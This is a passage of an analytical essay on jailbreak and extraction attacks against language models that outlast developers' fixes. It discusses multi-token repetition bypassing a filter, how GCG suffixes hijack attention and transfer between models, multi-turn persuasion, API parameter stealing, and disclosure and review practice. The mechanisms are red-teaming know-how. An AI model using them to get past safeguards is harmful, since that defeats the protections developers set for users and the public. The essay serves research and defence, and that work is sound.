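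Dropbox reported the variants on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days, but by 29 January its models were refusing a multi-token prompt from the report, and it allowed Dropbox to publish on 19 March. The refusal corresponds to the first step of the re-test and shows that OpenAI had blocked a reported string. Breitenbach and Wood inferred from it that the filter now covered repeated sequences in general, but one example can't establish that.

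Their account is inconsistent about when OpenAI added the first filter. They write in one place that OpenAI added it after the paper was published, and in another that it was already there by then. If OpenAI added it afterwards, the reported prompt probably still worked when the 90-day wait ended. In that case, the filter could explain Dark Reading's failed attempts only if it was in place by the time the journalists tried. Replaying the prompt on 27 November would have shown whether the filter was there before publication.

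In the peer-reviewed version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) state that the repeated-word attack no longer works but that the general problem of drifting remains. They also describe an attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. They expected this attack to be harder to stop without significant changes to the service, so a fix might have to limit what paying customers can do.

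### Training a fix on a few examples

OpenAI's first filter missed a close variant of the attack it was meant to stop, and a better fix might have covered it from the start. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how far a defence can generalise from very few examples. Even strong new defences had been broken publicly within hours of release, so they studied how quickly a developer could recover from a jailbreak instead of how to prevent every one.

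They took six known attack strategies, including PAIR and Crescendo, and gave each defence one or a few successful examples. For each strategy, a language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the examples, aimed at other harmful requests. The defence learned from these and from ordinary harmless prompts. The team tested it on new prompts made with the same strategies and on unseen variants of the strategies, such as ones with an extra layer of disguise.

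The best of the five defences, a retrained input classifier, needed one example of each strategy to cut the average success rate by 99.6% for familiar strategies and 93.6% for altered ones. If an attack had worked half the time, these cuts would leave it working 0.2% and 3.2% of the time. A set of automatically written string rules cut the success rate of familiar strategies more than 15-fold, but lost much more of its effect on altered ones than the classifier did. This fits what happened with ChatGPT's repeated words.

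When the classifier was trained on only the original examples, attacks using familiar and altered strategies still succeeded 12% of the time on average. Training it on the full set of imitations cut that rate to about 1.3%. A developer that receives a single prompt from a researcher can therefore do far more than block that prompt if it generates variants.

These results probably overstate how well the classifier would do against a determined attacker. The researchers chose the altered strategies in advance, and nobody designed an attack after studying the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the technique may find ways to exploit it. Their set-up also depends on the developer being able to recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is difficult if the answers look ordinary.

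Ming, Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese security company Sangfor, have since reported doing something similar with live traffic. Their paper, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), describes a system that updates a small classifier Sangfor sells. Once staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, AI models write about 4,000 training conversations, check them and retrain the classifier. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

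Half of those conversations are harmless. When the threat is a new style of jailbreak, the harmless ones use the same style, so that the classifier doesn't learn to reject prompts for their style alone. OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard, which refused to do a sum inside a jailbreak prompt, seems to have lacked a similar precaution.

Ming and colleagues report that in two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. That figure comes from the company that makes the product, and it counts updates that passed the company's tests, not attackers who gave up. The reported hours also seem to be counted from when staff confirm a threat, which leaves out the time before anyone notices it. Other adaptive defences also have trouble detecting new attacks. Some store past attacks and look for similar ones, so they need an example of an attack before they can stop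 it, and Ming and colleagues say they handle variants poorly. Another, AdaptiveGuard, retrains when a prompt looks unusual, so a harmful request in ordinary language may never trigger an update.

### Why a narrow fix can still be worth making

None of these fixes stopped everything, and some stopped little more than the reported prompts. They could still have prevented a good deal of misuse. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection, 632 did so only once, and the team thought most of these people were amateurs. Someone who copies a prompt from a website may well give up when it fails. An average success rate of 10% instead of 68% is a real obstacle for them, even if a more patient person can get it back up to 39%.

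The patient person also has to experiment, and the developer can detect each failed attempt, learn from it, or restrict the account because of it. A narrow fix can be ready in days, as it was after Dropbox's report, while broader training takes longer. Waiting for a complete solution would leave the published prompt working.

Peng and colleagues say this approach works best when each successful jailbreak does little damage, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do anything serious, because the developer then has time to respond. If one answer could cause great harm, even a quick response may come too late, because the first attacker to find a working variant already has that answer.

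A narrow fix also has drawbacks. Filters refuse some harmless prompts, and a developer that has stopped the embarrassing example may lose interest in the rest of the problem. The developer can reduce the second risk by saying plainly what it blocked. Dropbox's engineers would have known exactly what to test next from a notice such as "We now reject prompts that repeat a single token many times." Such a notice would also have helped attackers, but the engineers found the gap within days without one, and an attacker could have done the same.

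## Judging whether the weakness outlasts the fix

Dropbox's engineers got past OpenAI's first filter by repeating two tokens instead of one, and the old and new attacks clearly exploited the same weakness. Most cases are harder to judge. Suppose a developer blocks an adversarial suffix in March, and in June someone gets a harmful answer from the same chatbot by drawing it into a long story. The chatbot can still be jailbroken, but the two attacks may exploit unrelated weaknesses, so the June attack is poor evidence that the March fix was superficial.

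An author who claims that a fixed attack belongs to a vulnerability class has to connect it to attacks that still work and have the same cause. Four tests can help.

| Test | What would count as a pass | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Interfering with one mechanism inside the model weakens many of the attacks at once | Attacks that look alike may work in different ways |
| Cheap new instances | Someone who knows the method can make new working attacks at a stated cost in time, money or tries | Authors may count only the attempts that worked |
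| Presence across developers | The method works on models that several companies trained separately | One string may fail on a second model where a fresh search would succeed |
| Return on later models | The method, run afresh, works on models released after the fix | Old prompts may fail because they are old |

Only the shared cause is part of the definition. The other tests give indirect evidence, which researchers need because outsiders can't look inside a hosted model. If a method keeps producing working attacks with little effort, the developer has probably blocked some of its attacks without fixing the weakness they exploit. If it works on several companies' models, one company's careless training can't be the whole explanation. If it works on models that came out after the fix, at least one round of retraining has left the weakness in place.

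An attack can pass some of these tests and fail others, or pass on open-weight models and fail on hosted ones. Anyone who claims that an attack represents a class of weakness should therefore state which models and dates the claim covers.

### What the suffixes have in common

Two teams have looked inside open-weight models to see how GCG suffixes work. GCG is the automated search behind the 2023 attack. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 suffixes on a small version of Google's Gemma 2 and combined them with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts.

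Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's answer to mark where the answer begins. The model's attention mechanism carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the team cut particular connections between tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks to see which mattered. The attacks consistently failed when the team cut the connection from the suffix to those markers, but only occasionally when they cut the suffix's other connections. The team also took 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks and copied the model's internal activity at the markers from the successful attack into the failed one. In most pairs, the failed attack then worked.

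Jailbreak strings that look like unrelated gibberish seem to work through the same narrow mechanism. When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened that mechanism, they at least halved the attack's success with little harm to the model's ordinary performance.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked why some suffixes work on requests and models they were not built for. (Kolter, from the 2023 team, is one of the authors.) They started from an earlier discovery about refusal. A model represents each input as a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers can find a direction in those numbers that goes with refusing:

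v = (average activations for harmful requests) − (average activations for harmless requests).

Adding v to the activations for a harmless request tends to make the model refuse it, and subtracting v tends to make it answer a harmful one. If a request has activations a, and adding a suffix changes them to a_s, then the suffix's push away from refusal is

push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a_s, v⟩,

where the angle brackets (a dot product) measure how far the activations lie along v. A suffix that lowers this quantity from 5 to 1 has a push of 4.

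The team made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models. Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to also work on other requests and models. Similarity in meaning between two requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix built for one also worked on the other.

I think this is enough to say that GCG suffixes share a cause in the models the two teams studied. None of those models had more than 13 billion parameters, and some were old, so the finding may not extend to the largest hosted ones. A shared cause explains why other suffixes still work after one is blocked. It also means developers could weaken the whole family by targeting that cause. Halving the success rate leaves much of the weakness in place, but it does more than a filter for one string can.

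### Making new suffixes and moving them between models

Once programmed, GCG needs no human ingenuity, but it needs a lot of computing. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) reran it for their public benchmark, *JailbreakBench*, and counted 256,000 queries to the model for each suffix. The attack succeeded on 80% of requests to Vicuna and only 3% to Llama 2. The 2023 paper had reported 99% and 56% for the same kind of attack, with one suffix made for each request.

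Both are open-weight models, so a fix can't explain the difference. The benchmark paper attributes it mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Llama 2 was still vulnerable to another attack in the same benchmark, which combined an automatically found suffix with a hand-written template and succeeded on 90% of requests. A team that had tried only GCG would have greatly overestimated how well Llama 2 resisted this family of attacks.

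Chao and colleagues also tested suffixes built on Vicuna against two hosted snapshots, dated November 2023 and January 2024. The suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% of requests to GPT-4. After the team released the strings, the rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, which they thought was likely due to safety patches. Dated snapshots are supposed to stay the same, so OpenAI had either put a filter around them or changed them. Either way, the result doesn't show whether new strings would still have worked.

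The best evidence against easy transfer comes from Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated the search on three combinations of models that the 2023 team had used, made three suffixes with each, and tried them on 13 open-weight models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate over the plain request, so that a model's general tendency to answer didn't affect the result.

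The suffixes transferred to some models, such as Guanaco, but did very badly on Llama 2, Gemma and Starling. On one model from each of these families, they did not raise the success rate on average. Developers had trained all three families for safety with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, whereas the more vulnerable models had mostly just learned to imitate good answers. Searching for suffixes directly on the preference-trained models helped surprisingly little. Three suffixes built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised the success rate on that same model by an average of 4 percentage points, and suffixes built for one size of Llama 2 failed on the other.

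Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew few conclusions from either result because OpenAI might have patched both models without telling anyone. They claimed that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, and explicitly did not claim that none exist.

That qualification matters when we compare their results with those of Ben-Tov and colleagues, who found that most of their suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests tried and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The two studies used different models and judges, but they also looked at different parts of the range of suffix strength. If one suffix in twenty were strong, a team that made three would have an 86% chance of missing the strong ones (0.95³), while a team that made 1,200 would expect to find about 60. The average of three suffixes is a fair estimate of what one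 run of the search will give, but an attacker with time to spare cares more about the best of 1,200.

Weak transfer is also compatible with a weakness that every developer has, because each company's model could have its own working suffixes even if no suffix works on two of them. Anyone can check this on open-weight models by running the search on each. Attackers of a hosted model often depend on transfer, so its unreliability is a real obstacle for them.

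There is less evidence about later models, apart from Tan's finding that GCG succeeds less often on larger ones. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) reported that short suffixes could still reverse many answers from Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed options and writes no text. This supports the view that language models in general remain sensitive to odd strings at the end of an input. But Jev was sorting documents and making similar decisions, usually with no refusal to overcome, so the result doesn't show whether suffixes still jailbreak current chatbots.

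I would therefore call suffix attacks a vulnerability class in the open-weight models of 2023 to 2025 and in the hosted chatbots of 2023. For today's hosted chatbots, the claim needs a fresh search and a current date, because the 2023 results alone don't support it.

### Persuasion over several turns

The evidence for a shared cause is weaker for multi-turn attacks than for suffixes. In Crescendo, the best-known example, the attacker begins with harmless questions and gradually steers the model towards a harmful answer by referring back to its earlier replies. The argument that multi-turn attacks share a cause rests on their outward similarity and on the gap between what a model can do and what it will do. A plausible explanation is that each step looks reasonable given the conversation so far. But this is inferred from behaviour, without experiments like those on suffixes, and two multi-turn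 attacks might work for different reasons.

New instances are easy to produce because the attacker writes ordinary sentences, needs no access to the model's parameters, and can have another language model do the writing. A string filter has no fixed text to match because no two conversations are the same.

The weakness also appears in models from more than one company. *SoK* (2026), a survey ("systematisation of knowledge") with its own experiments, found that multi-turn or elaborately structured attacks succeeded about 53% to 80% of the time against even the most robust models it tested, including OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of those attacks used structure within a single prompt, so the range doesn't measure persuasion alone.

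The clearest case of a jailbreak working again on a later model is Echo Chamber, a multi-turn technique that the security company NeuralTrust published in June 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and within a day NeuralTrust reported that it had combined Echo Chamber with storytelling to get a harmful answer from the new model. OpenAI had had more than six weeks to read about the technique. NeuralTrust ran the method afresh instead of replaying an old conversation, as this test requires. But it didn't establish how often the method works, and it added the storytelling, so we can't tell whether the original technique would have been enough. NeuralTrust also sells protection for AI systems and benefits from such announcements.

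Multi-turn persuasion therefore does well on the three tests that outsiders can run, but there is little direct evidence on the test that defines a class. Suffix attacks show nearly the opposite pattern. An author could reasonably call both classes, but should say which kind of evidence supports the claim.

### Old attacks on newer models

Comparisons between generations of models seem at first to show steady improvement. Huang and colleagues applied 11 attacks to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting prompts on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and this trend was clearest within a model family. The 11 attacks included Crescendo but not GCG.

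The trend is probably real, but the study's design exaggerates it. The team built the prompts with the help of Llama 2 or GPT-4o-mini and apparently reused them unchanged on the other models. That works well enough for a fixed template, but it is a weak test of an attack like Crescendo, which is supposed to adapt to the target's replies. A newer model may also have been trained on examples of these attacks, all of which were public.

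Some attack success rates were low because smaller models sometimes failed to follow the more complicated prompts, not because the models were safer. They wrote something irrelevant instead, which the judge rightly counted as a failed attack. A model can therefore become easier to jailbreak as it gets better at following instructions, even if its safety training hasn't changed.

*SoK* tested whether newer models resist jailbreaks better merely because they have learned the benchmark. They improved on older models by 40.2% on HarmBench, a well-known older set of requests, and by 36.0% on a new set they were very unlikely to have seen. The researchers then trained two older models directly on HarmBench. Attacks still succeeded against those models 32.1% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the best newer models, so memorising the test can't account for most of the improvement. The improvement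 was far from universal, though, as attacks on DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen 3 model still succeeded up to 63% of the time.

A replay shows how well a model resists past attacks, but a developer mostly needs to know how well it will resist future ones. Researchers call an attack adaptive if they have redesigned it to take the defence into account. Liu and colleagues recount that adaptive attacks have repeatedly beaten defences that were reported to stop nearly all older attacks.

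The most recent comparison is evidence against steady progress, because the newest of the three models tested, Claude Fable 5.1, did worst. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran two kinds of attack on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt and develops the most promising ones based on the target's responses. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once, adding a persuasive justification, and gets no feedback. An attack counted as a success only if at least four out of five judge models from different companies agreed. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

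| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| One-shot persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |
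| Both attacks, if one judge out of five is enough | 10.39 | 4.45 | 9.91 |

The headline figures are calculated correctly from 902, 426 and 1,282 successes in 15,652 attempts on each model. With that many attempts, chance alone would move them by less than half a percentage point. But the comparison between the models is less reliable than that precision suggests.

Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round with a newer attacking model, so the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may come partly from a better attacker. Franco acknowledges this but argues that a better attacker should have raised the persuasion and tree-search rates by a similar factor, whereas the persuasion rate rose far more. I don't find this fully convincing, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, and a newer model might have improved at that in particular. Franco also says in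 the same discussion that the gap under tree search vanishes when empty replies are set aside, but the study's results still show 9.74% against 12.07%. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle how much the attacker contributed, but Franco has not done this.

Fable 5 is the most robust model at every threshold. The order of the other two depends on how many of the five judges are needed to count a success. If one or two are enough, Opus 4.8 is the least robust instead of Fable 5.1.

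Part of Fable 5's advantage came from returning empty replies in 44% of attempts. An attacker who gets an empty reply gains nothing, so the success rate across all attempts is the better measure of protection. To judge whether the underlying weakness is gone, we should exclude the empty replies. Among the remaining attempts, tree search worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8.

A single ranking also hides improvements. Tree search got Fable 5 to give harmful answers to 10.2% of the child-safety requests and Fable 5.1 to 5.5%, even though the newer model was more vulnerable overall. Anthropic may well have strengthened some safeguards and weakened others in the same release.

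Some old attacks have almost stopped working, at least in their published forms. Static disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The tree search and the persuasion method are also more than two years old but still worked, presumably because they produce new wording each time.

None of this measures multi-turn persuasion directly, because Franco's persuasion attack has only one turn. The tests also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic may use around its products, and these would probably lower the rates.

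Researchers usually test a model in its default state, with no role or tone set, which can also distort comparisons between generations. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested the same three attacks on seven models under different set-ups, such as instructions to act as an expert or use a casual tone. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, the attack succeeded more often under at least one of these set-ups than in the default state. A newer model that looks safer by default may lose that advantage once a business customises it.

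### Persistence and the cost of an attack

Suppose an author has shown that a class persists. People still disagree about what that means for the fixes.

One reading is that the fixes are superficial. Developers have had years to deal with these attacks, and the methods still work when rerun. Nguyen and colleagues found that an open-weight model that had first refused a request could give an unsafe answer when asked repeatedly. They describe this as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", meaning that safety training has only made the harmful answer less likely. If so, each fix changes how often an attack succeeds without removing the weakness, and a company that announces one may give its users false confidence.

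The opposing view is that security doesn't require attacks to be impossible. Locks and passwords work by making break-ins slow, expensive or risky. On this view, finding one more jailbreak proves very little, because people already expected one to exist, and the fix should be judged by how much harder that jailbreak was to find than the last one.

The best evidence for this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose roughly 40-fold, from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Someone who checks only whether a jailbreak exists would miss this change, because both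 models had one.

A little arithmetic shows why the cost matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the developer notices and bans the attacker with probability d. The chance of succeeding before being banned is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of leading to a ban (d), an attack that works half the time gets through before a ban 91% of the time. If a fix cuts the attack's success rate per attempt (p) to 5%, the attack still works, but it gets through before a ban only 34% of the time, and many attackers would give up sooner.

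The weak point in this argument is that only the first attacker has to put in the effort. If an expert spends 7 hours on a universal jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, the effort averages about 25 seconds per person. Making jailbreaks harder to find protects the public only if the finder keeps the jailbreak private, or if the developer notices it and blocks it quickly. Fast, narrow fixes therefore contribute to that protection, which somewhat weakens the case for dismissing them as superficial.

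AISI's figures also come from only two models and one subject, biological misuse, where developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards. Franco's tests covered a much wider range of harm, and the successful attacks took little effort. About half of the successful tree searches against each of the two Fable models needed only the first round of rewriting. These results don't contradict AISI's, because getting one answer to one request is much easier than finding a method that works across a whole field. But a large increase in the effort needed for biological misuse is weak evidence of how much effort it takes to get help with fraud.

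I think it's better to judge a fix by how much harder it makes the attack, and to judge what a developer says about the fix by whether the weakness persists. A company that says it has made an attack 40 times harder can be right even though the attack still works, but one new instance is enough to refute a claim that the problem is solved. The main exception, as with quick fixes, is a request for which a single answer could do enormous harm, because a determined group might be willing to spend 7 hours, or 700, getting it.

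Researchers could settle more of these disputes if they reported effort as carefully as they report success rates. AISI compared two different models, so it can't separate the effect of any one fix from the other changes between them. A team could measure how much effort a fix adds by logging the hours, queries and fees it took to find the first working attack, then searching again after the fix with the same limits. If it finds nothing within those limits, it can conclude that an attack now takes more effort, but not how much more, or that the class of weakness has disappeared.

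## Reviewing a paper whose attack no longer works

A reviewer who pastes a paper's prompt into a chatbot and gets a refusal learns very little about the paper, because its claim concerns an earlier system. If reviewers held the fix against the authors, researchers would have a reason not to tell developers about an attack until the conference had decided. But a weak paper doesn't become strong because a developer acted on it. People can still learn something useful from some attacks after the fix, while others leave only a list of prompts that used to work.

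### An attack that became more expensive

The best example of a fixed attack that deserved publication is a model-stealing attack rather than a jailbreak. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the secret parameters of OpenAI's hosted models by sending requests through the API. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, and the version published that year at ICML, a machine learning conference, already reports those changes.

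The attack depends on the last step of a model's calculation. After reading a prompt p, the model has a list of h numbers, g(p), and multiplies it by a table of parameters, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W · g(p).

W has a row for each token and a column for each of the h numbers. It has many more rows than columns; the LLaMA models, for instance, have 32,000 rows and at most 8,192 columns. Because W has fewer columns than rows, the scores can't vary freely. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points would lie on one plane. Someone who saw enough points could work out that h was 2. Carlini and colleagues found h the same way, by collecting more than h lists of scores and counting how many were independent of one another. A further calculation gave them W, except for an unknown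 change of coordinates.

OpenAI did not show users the complete lists, but the team reconstructed them using two API options, one that adjusted the scores of chosen tokens and one that displayed the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The team recovered W for two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also measured h for three other models, including two versions of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI confirmed that all five values of h were correct. At the company's request, they did not publish the values for GPT-3.5.

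That confirmation is unusually good evidence for an attack that outsiders can no longer repeat in the same way. OpenAI had little to gain from agreeing that someone had extracted secrets from its models, although one of the 14 authors worked there (nine worked at Google DeepMind). The confirmation was also clear because h is a number that the team could get right or wrong. A jailbreak's success rate depends on a judge, so a developer can't confirm it as cleanly.

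Carlini and colleagues say only that the companies' changes made the attack harder or more expensive. By their estimate, an API that refused to combine the two options would make the attack roughly ten times as expensive. Removing the option to adjust scores would have stopped every version of their attack, but customers had legitimate uses for it.

The mathematics still applies to any model with more tokens than columns, whatever the companies chose. Readers can check it on six open-weight models that the team also tested. The attack found h to within one on five of them. On the sixth, a small version of GPT-2, it gave 757, and the team showed that this model effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions, which its published description did not mention. API designers also learned from the paper that two options that look harmless can leak secrets when combined.

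A careful reviewer would still have asked whether the team carried out the attack on W on all five OpenAI models. The text says that it worked on all five, but a note to the results says that the team did not run it on three of them, to keep those models' parameters secure. The note is presumably right. The team could have cleared this up in one sentence during review, but an outsider can't do so now by rerunning the attack.

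### Accepted papers and uncounted rejections

Other conferences have accepted papers on attacks that had partly stopped working, or that targeted models likely to change.

| Paper | Conference | What had changed or could change | What readers could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | ICML 2024 | OpenAI and Google had changed their APIs | The mathematics, and tests on six open-weight models |
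| Shen and colleagues | CCS 2024 | A new snapshot resisted most of the prompts | The comparison between snapshots |
| Nasr and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | The repeated-word attack no longer worked | A second attack, and evidence that the model had memorised its training data |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | ICLR 2025 | Six of the ten models were hosted | Results on four open-weight models |

The last two rows show how authors can reduce their dependence on one product. Nasr and colleagues presented two attacks that recovered training data, so their paper did not rest on the one that OpenAI had blocked. Andriushchenko and Flammarion included Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, all of which people can download. But they used the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite the requests in the past tense. Anyone repeating the open-weight tests without the saved requests would need a different model for that step,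 and the new wording might work better or worse.

Each of these papers gave readers something that did not depend on the old attack still working. That may be why the conferences accepted them, but an acceptance doesn't show what the reviewers thought of the fix, or whether any of them noticed it. The four papers were also hand-picked, and all were accepted, so they don't include any paper that reviewers rejected because its attack had stopped working.

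ICLR posts its reviews publicly on OpenReview, including those of papers it rejects. Someone could count how often reviewers object that an attack has been fixed, that the model version isn't named or that they can't repeat a result, and record whether each paper was accepted. Nobody seems to have done this systematically, so we don't know how much a fix reduces a paper's chances of acceptance.

Whoever counts the scores should also look beyond them. In *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident*, ICLR said that its area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and write a recommendation, must also consider the authors' reply, the discussion and their own assessment. It also said that some reviewers commonly don't join the discussion. A low score for a fixed attack might therefore come from a reviewer who never responded to the authors' explanation.

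### Proving disclosure without giving a name

Reviewers may want evidence that the authors warned the developer. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but emails to a developer usually contain names, addresses and employers. The paper can instead include a sentence such as "We reported the attack to three developers on 4 March, with 20 examples, and two had replied by 1 April", which gives reviewers most of what they need without identifying the authors.

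The programme chairs run the review process and usually know who the authors are, so they can check the original emails and tell the reviewers whether these support the paper's account. Reviewers shouldn't write to the developer themselves, because that would reveal a confidential submission and perhaps its authors. If the developer never replied, proof that the authors emailed the developer should be enough, since they can't control whether they get a reply.

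A third party can also provide a record of disclosure. The "Time Bandit" jailbreak of ChatGPT-4o has a public entry, VU#733789, in CERT/CC's vulnerability database. The entry, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (current version July 2026), links to CERT/CC's disclosure policy and to press coverage. An entry like this lets a reviewer confirm, without relying on the developer, that the flaw went through a disclosure process. However, the entry or the linked articles may name the person who found the flaw, so anonymous authors should give the entry number to the chairs and leave it out of the manuscript.

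Some details can identify a team even when the names are removed. OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission in advance to extract parameters, and few groups would have received that. In an anonymous manuscript, "the developer approved the experiment in advance" would be safer than a description of the arrangement.

Authors shouldn't assume anonymity will hold, either. ICLR banned someone who had widely shared the names of its 2026 authors and reviewers, and reported that people had harassed them or tried to collude with them. The files authors upload as proof of disclosure should therefore contain no working prompts and only the personal information the chairs need.

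Six large conferences publish much of the research on attacks: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in machine learning, and USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS in computer security. Each issues a new call for papers every year, so authors should read the one for their own deadline instead of copying what an earlier paper did. They need to know whether they must tell the developer before submission or only before publication, whether the paper has to describe the disclosure, and who may see the evidence. A rule written for software may also assume that the flaw will have a dated patch. If the call doesn't settle these points for a hosted model, the authors can ask the chairs before they submit.

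### The case against another jailbreak paper

A real, well-documented and properly disclosed attack may still not be worth a conference paper. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an April 2025 blog post that ICLR also accepted as a poster, Rando complained that jailbreaks had become a new ImageNet, referring to the image-recognition contest in which research teams competed for slightly higher accuracy. Rando asked researchers to consider whether they had found a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit a known one. As evidence that small improvements matter little, Rando pointed out that people still test models with the original GCG attack rather than its slightly stronger successors.

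The post compares jailbreaks with buffer overflows, in which an attacker exploits a program that writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Rando says that after a famous article explained the technique, security researchers did not write hundreds of papers on yet another overflow. The important later work found fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw or defended against it.

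In a version of the post on ICLR Blogposts, Rando argues that showing a small change to an attack gets past a developer's patch contributes very little, because "we know that patches do not fix the underlying vulnerabilities".

That argument supports publishing the paper that first reported an attack, since a patch that leaves the vulnerability in place is no reason to reject it. The argument is less favourable to later papers that report a slightly altered version. But its premise is too general, because the best defence that Peng and colleagues tested also stopped most altered attacks. Researchers can't always know in advance whether a small change will get past a fix, so they could learn something from a careful comparison of several fixes. A single bypass, such as the one found at Dropbox, is useful mainly to the developer and its customers, and a blog post was enough for Dropbox's engineers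 to report theirs.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than earlier attacks on image classifiers. In the older work, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and success meant that the classifier chose the wrong label. Two teams could compare results because they were solving the same problem. A jailbreak can be any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence would technically count as a jailbreak, although it reveals nothing.

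Silent updates make the comparison worse, Rando and colleagues add, because outsiders often can't tell which version of a hosted system they are testing.

Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which would presumably prefer fewer papers about jailbreaks. However, the paper also criticizes developers' secrecy, and its authors object only to attacks that teach little. They have published attacks themselves. Rando, Carlini and Tramèr all worked on the training-data paper in the table above, and Carlini and Tramèr also worked on the model-stealing one.

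The claim that the field has barely improved worst-case security, meaning resistance to the best available attack, can now be disputed. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that its experts needed far longer to break a newer model than an older one, although they still succeeded.

### What reviewers have let through

The strongest data on mistakes in published papers come from *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen researchers examined 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two of them independently checked each paper for nine kinds of mistake, then settled their differences. Every paper had at least one, and authors had discussed only 15.7% of the cases.

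The most common problem was failing to identify the model precisely, for example by leaving out the snapshot. This was present throughout 53 of the papers (73.6%) and in parts of another nine. None of these 62 papers mentioned it. Thirty-four papers (47.2%) applied, or probably applied, findings from some models to others they had not tested.

Just over half of the 72 papers studied the security or safety of language models, and the others used models as tools, for instance to find bugs, so these figures aren't error rates for jailbreak papers. The count also excludes papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Still, all 72 papers had passed peer review, so reviewers evidently did not insist on the detail that matters most once a hosted model has changed.

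To see how much that detail matters, Evertz and colleagues gave each model a secret key and told it not to reveal it. They then made about 1,000 attempts to extract the key from each snapshot, using 16 kinds of attack that included jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the one from January 2024. Chance can't explain so large a difference. (It could explain the one between two GPT-4 snapshots, at 9.6% and 8.1%.)

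If a paper names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", a reviewer who tries the attack on another snapshot could find a success rate that differs by more than a factor of three in either direction. Shen and colleagues found a new safeguard against jailbreak prompts in the same November snapshot. The two studies used different attacks, so they don't show that OpenAI weakened that safeguard in January, but newer snapshots clearly aren't always harder to attack.

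Open-weight models have a similar problem. People often run quantized versions, whose parameters have been rounded to save memory. The attacks succeeded 15% of the time on one distributor's 4-bit copy of a small CodeLlama model and 58% of the time on another distributor's. Authors who want others to repeat their results need to name the exact file.

The paper also needs to state which version of a model it used as the judge. Evertz and colleagues repeated an earlier study that had used "GPT-4" to detect hateful posts about vaccines and other subjects. One GPT-4 snapshot found 82% of the hateful posts and another found 41%. If a jailbreak paper identifies its judge only as "GPT-4", its success rate is uncertain for the same reason.

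### What a single attack is good for

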